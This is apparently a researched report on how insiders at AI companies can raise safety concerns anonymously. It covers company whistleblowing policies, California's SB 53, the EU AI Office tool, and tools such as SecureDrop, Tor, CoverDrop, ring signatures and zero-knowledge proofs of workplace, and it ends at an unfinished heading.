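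A month later, Anthropic published its policy on reporting RSP violations. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, says Anthropic uses NAVEX's software for anonymous reports. AIWI interprets the policy as letting research partners and outside evaluators use the channel as well as staff, which would make it unusually open to hired testers. But the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, so it might not cover a danger that the RSP failed to anticipate. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, deal with other misconduct.

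Much less is public about the other companies. When AIWI began campaigning in July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, its *AI Companies* listed Google DeepMind, xAI and the French company Mistral, along with Anthropic, as having published none. Meta was not on that list, but AIWI credited only OpenAI with publishing a policy. An unpublished policy may still be good, and staff can presumably read it, but a job applicant, a contractor's lawyer or a regulator cannot easily compare it with a rival's.

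### The channel California requires

California law now requires the largest AI developers to give some employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

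They can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways.

The company must send monthly updates on its investigation, and any action it has taken, to the person who filed the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a compliance team to suppress a warning, but it also means more senior people see the text. If the engineer describes the danger without blaming anybody, the executive who pushed for the release will see it too.

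OpenAI's policy mentions SB 53 only to say that staff can report concerns under it to California's Attorney General. The policy doesn't describe monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors for safety concerns, though the company may provide both in practice.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the law. The law does not define a "reasonable" process, so an executive who might be the subject of a report could be in charge of the channel. It leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire for red-teaming. It also does not forbid a company from trying to find out who used the line. If a company opens the line only to covered employees, the pool of people who could have sent a report is small from the start, whatever the report contains. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,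 attributes some of the law's narrowness to late amendments.

Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's hotline. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't require the hotline to be anonymous or confidential, so a caller's privacy depends on the office's own practice. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports it has reviewed, with identifying details removed. These summaries should give the first official figures on how often AI staff in California report.

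### The European AI Office's tool

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened its own channel at the end of November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to such a company send documents anonymously in any official EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox. These people include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A contract red-teamer whom SB 53 does not cover could therefore use it.

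The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback on what it has done may take three months, or six in exceptional cases, which is slow if a model will be on sale in two weeks. The report must also concern a breach of the AI Act, so a lawful danger may fall outside the tool's scope. Pingen notes that the EU's ban on retaliation was due to cover these reports only from 2 August 2026, and that until then confidentiality was the main safeguard.

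Insiders also have to pick the right form. The AI Office has a separate complaints page, open to the public, and the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details.

The whistleblower tool may run on the same commercial software as OpenAI's line. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, has a page about the tool that gives an address at integrityline.app, and OpenAI's line is at integrityline.com. If so, an insider would see much the same mailbox on both, but a regulator in Brussels reads the messages sent through the tool, while OpenAI reads those sent through its own line.

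### Do tip lines work?

There are hardly any figures from AI companies, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The largest academic study, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), uses a hotline provider's records of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. Companies also had fewer lawsuits when reports were more detailed and when managers followed up more often, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

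The study is good evidence that having many complaints doesn't mean a company is badly run, but it is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent harm. Well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. Internal reporting could also reduce lawsuits by keeping problems away from outsiders, whether or not the company fixes them. An AI lab could therefore face fewer lawsuits and still release a dangerous model.

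NAVEX's newer figures cover 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations. At the typical organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators found 34% of the anonymous reports at least partly correct, compared with 50% of the named ones. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but nobody else has a dataset of this size.

The gap may be wider than 16 points, because NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed because they had too little information. Investigators are more likely to run out of information when the sender never reopens the mailbox. As a hypothetical example, suppose they close 30 of every 100 anonymous reports and 10 of every 100 named ones for lack of information. They would then uphold 34% of the remaining 70 anonymous reports, or about 24, and 50% of the remaining 90 named reports, or 45, which is a gap of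 about 21 points.

On the other hand, people tend to report different things anonymously. NAVEX's totals across all organisations for 2025 show how much the subject matters:

| Subject of report | Share anonymous | Share substantiated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy and protection | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
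| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

A complaint about a faulty product can be checked against physical evidence or test records, while a complaint about discrimination may rest on two people's conflicting accounts. Part of the difference between named and anonymous reports probably comes from the different subjects they cover. A warning about a failed AI safety test seems more like a product complaint, because an investigator with access to the test files could check it without knowing who sent it.

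Reports about product safety are rare. In 2025, the typical organisation received 1.65 reports of all kinds per 100 employees, which would be about 50 a year at a company with 3,000 staff. Only 0.69% of all reports concerned product quality and safety, so that company would get about one every three years. An AI company would surely receive more, but its compliance team may still have far more practice with workplace disputes than with model evaluations.

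The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays people whose information leads to large penalties, and accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. In its 2019 financial year, seven of the eight award recipients had also told their company, according to the SEC (2020). According to Freshfields' *SEC's whistleblowing program reports record-breaking tips and awards*, 63% of recipients over the programme's first six years were current or former insiders, and 83% of those insiders had raised the matter internally first. For 2021, JD Supra puts the share who went to their company first at more than 75%.

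These numbers suggest that most successful whistleblowers try their employer first, perhaps often by talking to a manager rather than using a hotline. They don't measure how often that works, since someone whose company fixes the problem has no reason to go to the SEC. The figure may also be higher because the SEC can increase an award for someone who used internal channels. The SEC has since stopped publishing the share. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that two people sent about 12,000 of the year's roughly 27,000 tips, which illustrates how much sorting an open line can require.

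### When the company investigates itself

The main objection to internal tip lines is that the company under suspicion controls everything that happens after a report arrives. It chooses the investigator, decides what counts as misconduct, and judges whether its own response was adequate. A vendor running the line can protect the sender's network address but cannot delay a model release.

Few AI companies have promised strong independent checks on such decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check a company's work from outside the team responsible for it. The study graded written commitments, so a company with good auditors but a vague document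 would also score badly.

AIWI's campaign asks companies to begin by publishing their reporting policies. More than 30 organisations and experts support it, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. At AIWI's level 0, a company says only that it has a policy and gives a contact address. At level 1, it publishes the full policy, including who can report, how it investigates and what protection it offers. At level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and resolved. AIWI says many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's system. It also accepts that a company could publish everything and still have a poor system.

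The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the campaign some support. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) cites the code, which lists publishing a whistleblower policy as one example of a healthy risk culture. The code only encourages this, so a company can sign it without publishing a policy.

The companies have mostly responded by publishing policies. OpenAI released its first after the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that version quite general, with few specific guarantees. The January 2026 version adds deadlines and a step-by-step process, which partly address this criticism. Anthropic released its RSP policy within five months of the campaign's launch, and had publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Neither company's policy gives an outside body control of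 an investigation.

Staff would learn more from published results than from published rules, especially if the figures included how many people who reported were still employed a year later. But a company that receives only one or two safety reports a year would have to be careful not to expose the people who made them. If its annual summary mentioned that it had upheld one complaint about a cyberattack evaluation, suspicion could fall on the six people who ran the test.

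## What do secure drop systems hide?

A *secure drop system* is software that takes documents and messages while hiding the sender's network address and encrypting the content. The operator of a tip line can record that address, so the sender has to trust the operator's promise not to. With a secure drop system, the receiver never gets the address and so cannot leak it or hand it to a court. Newsrooms are the best-known users, but some public authorities run such systems too.

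### One submission through SecureDrop

The programmer Aaron Swartz and the journalist Kevin Poulsen designed the first version of SecureDrop, which *The New Yorker* launched in May 2013. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, took over its development, and newspapers including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* have set up their own copies.

Suppose one of the six engineers who ran the cyberattack test wants to send the results to a newspaper. At home, on a personal laptop, the engineer opens Tor Browser, a free browser that sends traffic through a network of volunteer-run computers called relays. The browser chooses three relays and encrypts the traffic in three layers, and each relay removes one layer. The first relay receives the engineer's internet address and the third receives the traffic's next destination, but neither relay receives both.

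The newspaper's SecureDrop site is an *onion service*, which people can reach only through Tor. The visitor and the server each connect through their own chain of relays, and the two chains meet in the middle, which hides each side's network address from the other.

The site gives the engineer a codename made of random words, which works as a login. The engineer types a message and attaches the file. The server encrypts both with the newspaper's public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt them, and it stays on a laptop that never goes online. According to SecureDrop's documentation, a journalist downloads the encrypted file on one computer and carries it by hand to this laptop, called the Secure Viewing Station. Any malware in the file can't send anything out from there because the laptop has no internet connection. The journalist can also strip metadata on the laptop before printing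 or exporting the document.

To reply, the journalist leaves a message on the server, encrypted with a key that the codename unlocks. The engineer must return through Tor and enter the codename to read it. As with a tip line's mailbox, nobody can alert the engineer that an answer is waiting.

All this slows down a conversation. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues interviewed five journalists at *The Guardian* for *CoverDrop White Paper* (2025) and found that reporters there had no direct access to SecureDrop. A small technical team relayed messages for them. A newer product, SecureDrop Workstation, may shorten the wait by doing the work of both computers on one machine divided into isolated compartments. It left its pilot stage in 2024, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025).

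### Who can see what

What an observer can learn depends on where they sit:

| Observer | What they can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, if the engineer uses the office network | That a device connected to Tor, when, and roughly how much it sent | The site and the content |
| Employer, if the engineer uses a company laptop | Possibly everything typed or opened | Nothing reliably |
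| Home internet provider | That the household connected to Tor, when, and roughly how much it sent | The site and the content |
| Someone in control of the running server | The codename, message and documents as they arrive | The engineer's network address |
| Journalist | The message, the documents and anything the engineer gives away in them | The engineer's network address |

The server is the weakest point on the newspaper's side. Nater, Santana and Wahl pointed out in a student project that SecureDrop is not end-to-end encrypted, because the server receives each message in readable form before encrypting it. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, a list of what each kind of attacker could achieve, acknowledges this and adds that readable submissions may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. Newsrooms therefore keep the server on their own premises. Someone who steals it while it is switched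 off gets only encrypted submissions.

The planned replacement would encrypt a message before it leaves the source's browser. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker et al., 2026) describes the design and formally analyses its security. The design would let a newsroom rent a cloud server without trusting the cloud company to keep messages secret. The Freedom of the Press Foundation plans to deploy it and scheduled the first integration work for 2026. But a website normally sends the browser the code that does the encrypting, so an attacker who controls the site could send code that doesn't encrypt. The foundation is building a separate tool, WEBCAT, that lets the browser check the code before running it.

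The engineer's own belongings can also be evidence. Tor Browser leaves traces on a laptop that show somebody used the browser, though not which sites they visited, unless an attacker gets into the laptop during the submission. A codename on a slip of paper is worse, because anyone who finds it can log in, show that the engineer visited the site, and read any replies the engineer has not deleted.

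### GlobaLeaks

The project behind GlobaLeaks, another free system, began in December 2010. Any organisation can run its own copy, and several thousand projects had done so by 2023. Its users include newsrooms and companies, but also public bodies such as Barcelona's city government and Italy's anti-corruption authority. A regulator that wants to hear from AI insiders is therefore more likely to choose it than SecureDrop.

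GlobaLeaks works more like a tip line's web form. The organisation writes a questionnaire and decides which staff members receive the answers. The sender gets a numeric receipt, which works like SecureDrop's codename. Recipients read the report in an ordinary browser instead of on an offline laptop, which is easier for a small office, but malware in an attachment is more likely to do harm.

GlobaLeaks supports onion services, but an operator can also let people submit reports over the ordinary web. An employer or internet provider can then see that somebody connected to a whistleblowing site, and usually which one. The onion address is safer for an insider who has the choice.

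### Using Tor can attract attention

More than four million people use Tor at any given moment, according to the Tor Project's fundraising post *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), but an employer can compare the engineer with just the people on its own network. In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed a bomb threat through Tor from the campus wi-fi. According to the FBI's affidavit, the university found that the student had used Tor in the hours before the emails arrived, and the student confessed when agents asked. Tor hid the connection between the student and the emails, but very few other people on campus would have been using Tor that morning.

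Connecting from home avoids most of this. Tor also offers *bridges*, unlisted relays that can disguise the connection. Neither helps much against a state that can watch both the engineer's connection and the newspaper's and match the timing and volume of their traffic. Ordinary browsing can also give someone away. *What is SecureDrop?*, from the hacker magazine 2600, warns sources that regularly checking the magazine's website or social media could flag them.

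Tor can also be hard to reach when an insider urgently needs it. The Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.17* (2026) reports that attackers flooded the network with connections in November 2026, affecting most relay operators. During the attack, an insider might have struggled to send a warning about a model due for release the following week.

### Hiding among newspaper readers

*Cover traffic* is meaningless data that people send so that real messages don't stand out. CoverDrop, a system from the University of Cambridge, gets it from the readers of a newspaper's phone app. For their paper *CoverDrop* (2022), Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues began with two workshops with British news organisations and concluded that whistleblowers had no secure way to make first contact. Sources typically sent an insecure message first and moved to something like SecureDrop later, when the first message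 might already have exposed them.

*The Guardian* first deployed a revised version in April 2025 and launched it publicly as Secure Messaging that June. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that each time a reader closes the Guardian app, it waits for a random period, averaging about ten minutes, and then sends two encrypted messages of a fixed size. For almost every reader, both are dummies. If the engineer has written to a journalist, the real message replaces a dummy, so someone watching the network sees the same traffic from the engineer as from any other reader.

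The app encrypts a real message twice, first for the journalist and then for the CoverNode, a server on the newspaper's premises. The CoverNode removes the outer layer, throws away the dummies, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch, adding new dummies so that every batch is the same size. Each journalist's software downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message, but succeeds only with those meant for that journalist. Replies go back the same way, and every reader's app downloads them.

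The white paper gives an example with invented but plausible traffic. Thirty million people have the app, and up to five million open it each day. They send between 85,000 and 850,000 messages an hour, of which 50 to 100 are real. The CoverNode publishes a batch of 500 once it has received more than 500,000 messages, or more than 100,000 if an hour has passed since the last batch. On average, a message waits there 17 to 30 minutes.

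These thresholds suit a newspaper with a large readership. At 850 messages an hour, one-hundredth of the lower traffic figure, the CoverNode would need almost five days to reach 100,000. A small newsroom would have to lower the threshold and hide its sources in a smaller crowd. An AI regulator would have even more difficulty, since few people would keep its app on their phones.

CoverDrop also tries to protect someone whose phone is seized. Every copy of the app creates an encrypted storage file of the same size, whether or not its owner ever contacts a journalist, so the engineer can plausibly say the file is there because they read the news. A source unlocks the file with a passphrase of three random words if the phone has a suitable security chip, or five if it doesn't. The chip makes each guess take about a second, so trying every three-word combination would take around 14,000 years.

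### CoverDrop's limits

The engineer's message has to fit into 512 bytes after compression, which is usually a little over 800 characters. That is enough to describe a failed test but not to prove it happened, and the system does not accept documents. A journalist who wants documents has to ask the engineer to use SecureDrop or the post, and the engineer may then need Tor after all.

The app fetches replies at most once every 24 hours, so a few questions and answers can take most of a week. Messages disappear after 14 days, which protects the engineer but can also end a conversation if the engineer stops checking.

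On most phones, the deniable storage protects someone only if the attacker copies the phone's contents no more than once. An attacker with two copies from different dates could compare the files and see a change. The designers assume that people will notice when someone has taken their phone, and will reset it afterwards. The system offers only limited protection against spyware such as Pegasus, which can record the screen. The newspaper also has to be honest, because whoever holds the CoverNode's keys can tell real messages from dummies.

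The crowd may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose a fifth of the engineer's colleagues have the Guardian app. Of the other five people who ran the test, one will have it on average. If the employer learns that the report came through the app, and can see from the office wi-fi whose phones use it, it can narrow six suspects to about two. Tor would hide the engineer less well. If 1% of staff use it, the chance that any of the other five does is about 5%, so the engineer would usually be the only one. If the phone stays off the office wi-fi, the employer can't see the app or Tor there. This matters for someone who installs the app the day after an argument at work, because the timing could also point to them.

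A security firm has audited CoverDrop, and Gardner (2025) quotes a project member saying that other newsrooms could use its open-source code. Tobitt (2026) reports that *The Guardian* says the system brings in tips of "much higher quality". That is the newspaper's own judgement, and it is better evidence that people can use the system than that it keeps them safe. If an employer quietly identified a source, the case might never appear in any figures.

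### Sharing trust between servers

CoverDrop's users have to trust one newspaper. Researchers have built systems that divide that trust among several servers, preferably run by organisations with no reason to cooperate against a source.

In the simplest form, two servers each keep a table of numbers. To post a message in row 7, the engineer sends one server a list of random numbers, one for each row, and sends the other the same list with the message added to row 7. Each list looks random on its own, so neither server's operator can tell which row changed. Everyone else sends a pair of lists too, and most pairs contain no message. At the end of the round, the servers subtract one table from the other, and only the messages remain. Nobody can link a message to its sender unless the servers' operators compare the lists.

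*Riposte* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and Mazières, 2015) made this practical by compressing the lists and catching users who try to corrupt the table. Its three-server version handled 2,895,216 users in 32 hours, or about 25 a second, and was secure as long as no two servers colluded. *Express* (Eskandarian and colleagues, 2021) needs only two servers and stays secure if one of them is malicious. It delivers messages to private mailboxes, which suits a source writing to a journalist, and it used less than a hundredth of Riposte's bandwidth.

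Neither is meant for large files. Newman, Servan-Schreiber and Devadas designed *Spectrum* (2022) for a few people who publish a lot of data while many others provide cover. Using two servers, at least one of which had to be honest, a user could publish one gigabyte in 13 hours and 20 minutes while hidden among 10,000 people. The other users also have to send dummy files, and it is unclear why 10,000 people would upload gigabytes to protect a stranger. All three systems are research prototypes, whereas people can use SecureDrop and CoverDrop today.

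*Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (Agrikola, Couteau and Maier, 2022) examines whether a source could do without trusted servers. In its setting, everyone posts in public under their own name, and the posts together are meant to reveal a secret message without showing who put it there. The paper proves that no such protocol can both deliver the message almost every time and hide the sender to the standard cryptographers normally demand. Roughly speaking, only the real sender's posts bring readers closer to the message, and a patient observer can measure whose posts those are.

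The same paper also describes a partial way round the proof. If the observer has only a limited advantage in computing power, the chance of exposure can be made small. But the construction needs an idealised way of making a program's inner workings unreadable, which doesn't yet exist in practice. For now, an insider has to trust somebody, such as a newspaper, a set of server operators or the volunteers who run Tor.

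### How long will a report stay secret?

An insider may need protection for as long as they work in the industry. Someone who copies their encrypted messages today can keep them in case it becomes possible to read them later. Cryptographers have long worried that quantum computers will make this possible, and the US standards body NIST has published *post-quantum* methods designed to resist attacks by those computers.

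A more immediate reason to switch came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which both companies are adopting for their own systems by mid-2027. Both have restricted access to the findings. Nothing suggests that either would use them to read its employees' messages, but their staff work for the only organisations publicly known to have found the weaknesses.

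SecureDrop's threat model relies on RSA encryption with 4,096-bit keys. According to Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* reported that the new findings do not break RSA even with 2,048-bit keys, so stored submissions are probably safe from them. A large quantum computer could still decrypt those submissions. The planned SecureDrop protocol combines older and post-quantum encryption, so an attacker would have to break both. Software for the file-encryption standard that SecureDrop uses can already do something similar, as Sequoia PGP (2025) describes, but newsrooms would need new keys, and files that somebody has already copied would still have only the older encryption.

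The damage to CoverDrop could be greater. The June 2025 white paper describes a design that uses an older method, Curve25519, throughout, with no post-quantum layer. Journalists' software deletes its message keys after two weeks, which normally stops a later thief from reading old messages, but would not stop an attacker who could work out a private key from the public one. That attacker could also tell real messages from dummies in recorded traffic, and so find out who had been writing to journalists, even years later. It is not publicly known whether the December findings affect Curve25519.

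Tor is partway through the change to post-quantum encryption. It encrypts each link between computers, and inside that it encrypts the traffic separately for each relay. In June 2026 about 45% of reachable relays supported post-quantum protection for the links, up from about 28% in January, according to the Tor Project's *Post-Quantum Cryptography in Tor's TLS Layer* (2026). Tor Browser uses this protection whenever the first relay supports it, which protects the engineer against an internet provider that records the connection. To protect against a dishonest first relay, Tor would also have to upgrade the inner layers. Mathewson was still comparing ways to do this in March 2025 (*Options for postquantum circuit extension handshakes*). The one he thought best for the long term would increase the data needed to set up each layer from 180 bytes to 3,360.

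### What encryption cannot fix

None of these systems changes a report's content. The employer can still use the engineer's writing style and the access logs for the results file to try to identify them, just as it could if the report had been emailed. A company laptop may also record a message before it is encrypted.

The receiver can also expose a source, as The Intercept did when it showed the government its copy of Reality Winner's document. Journalists whom Hugenroth and colleagues interviewed often asked SecureDrop sources to switch to Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal is quicker, but the source has to install it and may stand out if few colleagues use it.

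The same journalists said that a source rarely stays completely anonymous to the reporter, who may have to confirm, for instance, that the person works where they say they do. Many first messages are too vague to act on, such as "I know about a major corruption story", so the Guardian app now prompts people for context. Those added details may also shorten the list of suspects. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service could also write a convincing 800-character message about a failed test, and the encryption would hide their identity as well as it hides the engineer's.

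## Can someone prove they work at a lab without saying who they are?

A regulator who receives an anonymous warning about an AI model has to judge whether the writer could know what they claim to know. The writer may be an engineer who tested the model, a prankster, a spy, or a rival company hoping to delay a release. Asking for a name or a staff badge would settle the question but reveal who the writer is. Cryptographers have found ways for the writer to prove something narrower, that they belong to a certain group, without showing which member they are.

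### One signature, ten possible signers

With an ordinary digital signature, each person has a secret key and a matching public key that anyone can look up. The person signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check who signed it. A signature from the engineer would convince the regulator but also identify the engineer.

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) proposed the *ring signature*, which shows that a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. In the paper's example, a cabinet minister named Bob wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. Bob signs the story using his own secret key and the public keys of the whole cabinet. The journalist can check that somebody in the cabinet signed it, and can publish the signature so that readers can check too. The journalist can't name the source, even if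 a judge orders it, because the journalist doesn't know who it is.

Suppose the engineer wants to hide among nine colleagues who have public keys. Each public key works like a scrambler that turns one number into another. Anyone can run it forwards, but only the owner of the secret key can run it backwards. With small numbers and some simplification, the engineer signs like this:

1. A standard formula turns the message into a target between 0 and 99, say 62.
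2. The engineer picks a random number for each of the nine colleagues and scrambles it with that colleague's public key. The nine results add up to 447.
3. Only the last two digits count, so the total stands at 47, and the engineer's own result must be 15 to reach 62.
4. The engineer uses their secret key to find the number that scrambles to 15.
5. The engineer sends the message, the ten public keys and the ten unscrambled numbers.

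The regulator scrambles all ten numbers and checks that the total ends in 62. The engineer chose nine of them freely and worked backwards to find the other, but all ten look equally random. Someone with none of the ten secret keys could not have made the total end in 62, at least with the very long numbers that real keys use.

Rivest and colleagues found that a forger can sometimes beat plain addition even with long numbers. Their scheme feeds the results through a chain of encryption steps instead, and the chain has to end at the number it started from. If *y*₁ to *y*₁₀ are the scrambled results, *v* is a random starting number, *E* is encryption with a key derived from the message, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, the regulator checks that

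*E*(*y*₁₀ ⊕ *E*(*y*₉ ⊕ … *E*(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*) …)) = *v*.

Someone who has only the signature has a one-in-ten chance of guessing who signed, even with unlimited computing power. Anyone who breaks all ten keys years later could forge new signatures but still couldn't tell who made the old one.

### Missing keys and unwilling colleagues

Few people at AI companies have a public key tied to their name. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* finds only one real use of ring signatures, in the cryptocurrency Monero, where they make payments hard to trace. *A Quick Intro to Ring Signatures* attributes this to services such as Gmail, which manage account security so that users never handle keys. A tool named Nostringer can make ring signatures from the keys of Nostr, a small social network whose users manage their own keys. But nobody has formally audited the tool, and lab staff have little reason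 to join Nostr.

The engineer also doesn't need the nine colleagues' consent, only their public keys, so they may first hear of the report when the company's investigators ask them about it. If the ring included everyone in the staff directory, each person would be under less suspicion.

### Group signatures and anonymous credentials

In a *group signature* scheme, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, a manager enrols members who have agreed to take part and gives each a special key. Any member can then sign for the group, and outsiders can't tell who signed, but the manager can. Rivest and colleagues objected that the prime minister might control the manager. At an AI company the manager would probably be the employer, the party the engineer most needs to hide from.

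An *anonymous credential* lets its holder prove that they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. In the scheme Slamanig (2025) describes in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, an issuer, such as the lab, signs a set of facts about an engineer, perhaps their name, employer, team and start date. The engineer can later prove to a regulator that the issuer signed "employer: this lab" and keep everything else hidden. Even if the lab and the regulator compare their records, they can't tell whose credential produced the proof. Chaum described the idea in 1985, and other cryptographers had worked out how to build it by the early 2000s, but Slamanig notes that it still isn't widely used.

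A lab that issues credentials could refuse to give them out, cancel them when people resign, or keep a list of who asks for one. Giving every employee a credential on their first day would make that list useless. A dishonest lab could still sign each person's credential with a different key, which would link every proof to the person who made it. Staff would therefore need to check that the lab uses the same key for everyone. A regulator or trade union could issue credentials instead, but it would first have to find out who works at the lab. It would then hold a list of people interested in reporting, which the lab or a hostile actor might want.

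### Proving a work address

Insiders may not need a new credential, because they already have a work email account. Most mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages to guard against spam and forgery, and the signature covers the sender's address and the content. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an insider can use one to prove that they hold an email signed by the lab's server.

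*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta et al., 2026) presents software that makes such proofs on the user's own computer. An engineer would send an email from work to a personal account, then use the software to prove that the lab's signature on the email is valid and that the sender's address ends in the lab's domain. Whoever checks the proof learns the domain but not the engineer's name or the email's text. On a recent MacBook, a proof took as little as 3.8 seconds to make and about 0.2 seconds to check. Londhe and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody can tell two employees' proofs apart if both reveal only the domain.

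A signed email from the lab does not show that its holder works there, since rejected job applicants have them too. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a fix that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built with Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers. The tool generates a random grocery list, which the insider emails from a work address to a personal one. The insider then uploads the email. Because the tool chose the list in advance, it can check that the insider wrote the email.

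The employer sees only someone emailing themselves a shopping list, which is far safer than a confirmation link from a whistleblowing site arriving in a work inbox. But the demo and the code are public, so a suspicious employer could search its mail for lists in the same format. The uploaded email also contains the sender's address, so the insider has to trust the server that checks it unless the tool adds a zero-knowledge proof like that of Londhe and colleagues.

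The same project built two prototypes that don't use work email. One checks whether the insider is on the company's network and disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. Guests on the network could also pass this test, and smaller companies often have no recognisable block of network addresses.

The other method works if LinkedIn or GitHub has already verified the insider's work email address. A browser extension proves what the site showed and blacks out the name, and former staff can use it if they verified the address before leaving. Trapp writes that this happens entirely on the user's device. Notes by a developer, mempirate (2025), suggest that the receiver still has to trust a third party. The user and the website share the same encryption keys, so the user could alter the record of what the site sent, and tools of this kind need the third party to vouch for it.

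StealthNote is a public message board that lets people prove where they work without saying who they are. Users sign in with a work Google account, and Google returns a signed token that contains their name, email address and company domain (Lisa A., *StealthNote*, 2025). The browser turns the token into a zero-knowledge proof. Everyone can see the message and the domain and check Google's signature, but the name and email address stay on the user's device.

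Google still learns that the engineer signed in, because the token it creates contains the app's identifier and the time, as mempirate's notes show. Companies that use Google accounts can often also see which outside apps their staff sign in to, and at Google DeepMind the employer is also the sign-in provider. If only three employees used StealthNote in the week a post appeared, the sign-in log narrows the author down to those three, even though the proof alone could have come from any of thousands of employees.

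### One person posing as five

With a plain ring signature, one employee could send five reports that seem to come from five people. A *linkable* ring signature prevents this by adding a tag computed from the signer's secret key. The same person always produces the same tag, so the receiver can see that one unknown person sent all five. The tag also lets an insider add evidence later and show that it comes from the original source.

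Linking reports makes the writer easier to identify, though. If one letter comes from somebody who attended a meeting in March and another from somebody who tests cyberattacks, the tag shows that both facts are true of the same person. *BioBind* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which each member has one stable pseudonym per application. A newspaper and a regulator could then each recognise a returning source without being able to discover that the other has the same source. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for the whole internet, and adds that the issuer must give each person only one credential, since somebody with five could pose as five people.

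Anyone who obtains the engineer's secret key can also recompute the tag and confirm who wrote the report, which is impossible with the plain version. Insiders therefore need to create their keys on their own devices, because an employer that created the keys for its staff could identify anyone who used one to report.

*Traceable* signatures are designed so that the signer can be unmasked, which should deter malicious reports. Yu, Jie and Li (2025) design a government reporting site on this principle in *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption*. A supervision centre helps create the reporter's key and picks the other members of the ring at random, and a set number of supervisors must agree before any of them can open a report. The reporter therefore depends on the supervisors' judgement as well as their security. At Barclays, Staley wrongly thought that an unsubstantiated letter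 had lost its protection, and supervisors could make the same mistake about a report they cannot confirm.

Yu and colleagues' scheme also lets a member of the ring prove that they did not sign. This seems fair to colleagues who never agreed to take part, but an employer could ask all ten members for that proof and identify the engineer as the only one who can't give it.

Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* describes a safer kind of deniability, in which the receiver becomes convinced that a member of the ring sent the message but cannot convince anybody else. A thief who stole the regulator's files could not prove that the warning was genuine, but the regulator could not prove it either if it needed the message as evidence in court.

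### Three thousand colleagues or six

The engineer can choose how much to prove. Proving only that they work at a company of 3,000 people hides them well, but an accountant or a cook there could prove the same thing. If the engineer proves they belong to the team that ran the cyberattack test, the regulator learns much more, but there are only six possible authors. Slamanig points out that a system can technically count as unlinkable with only two possible users, although it then gives very little anonymity.

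If the message quotes the jailbreak that worked, the employer can still narrow the suspects to the same six people. Proving that the writer works at the company adds little to that risk, because an employer that reads a detailed report will already assume an insider wrote it. Proving that the writer is on the team can still do harm, because without that proof any of the six could say that somebody outside the team must have heard about the jailbreak over lunch.

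### Is this "verifiably anonymous"?

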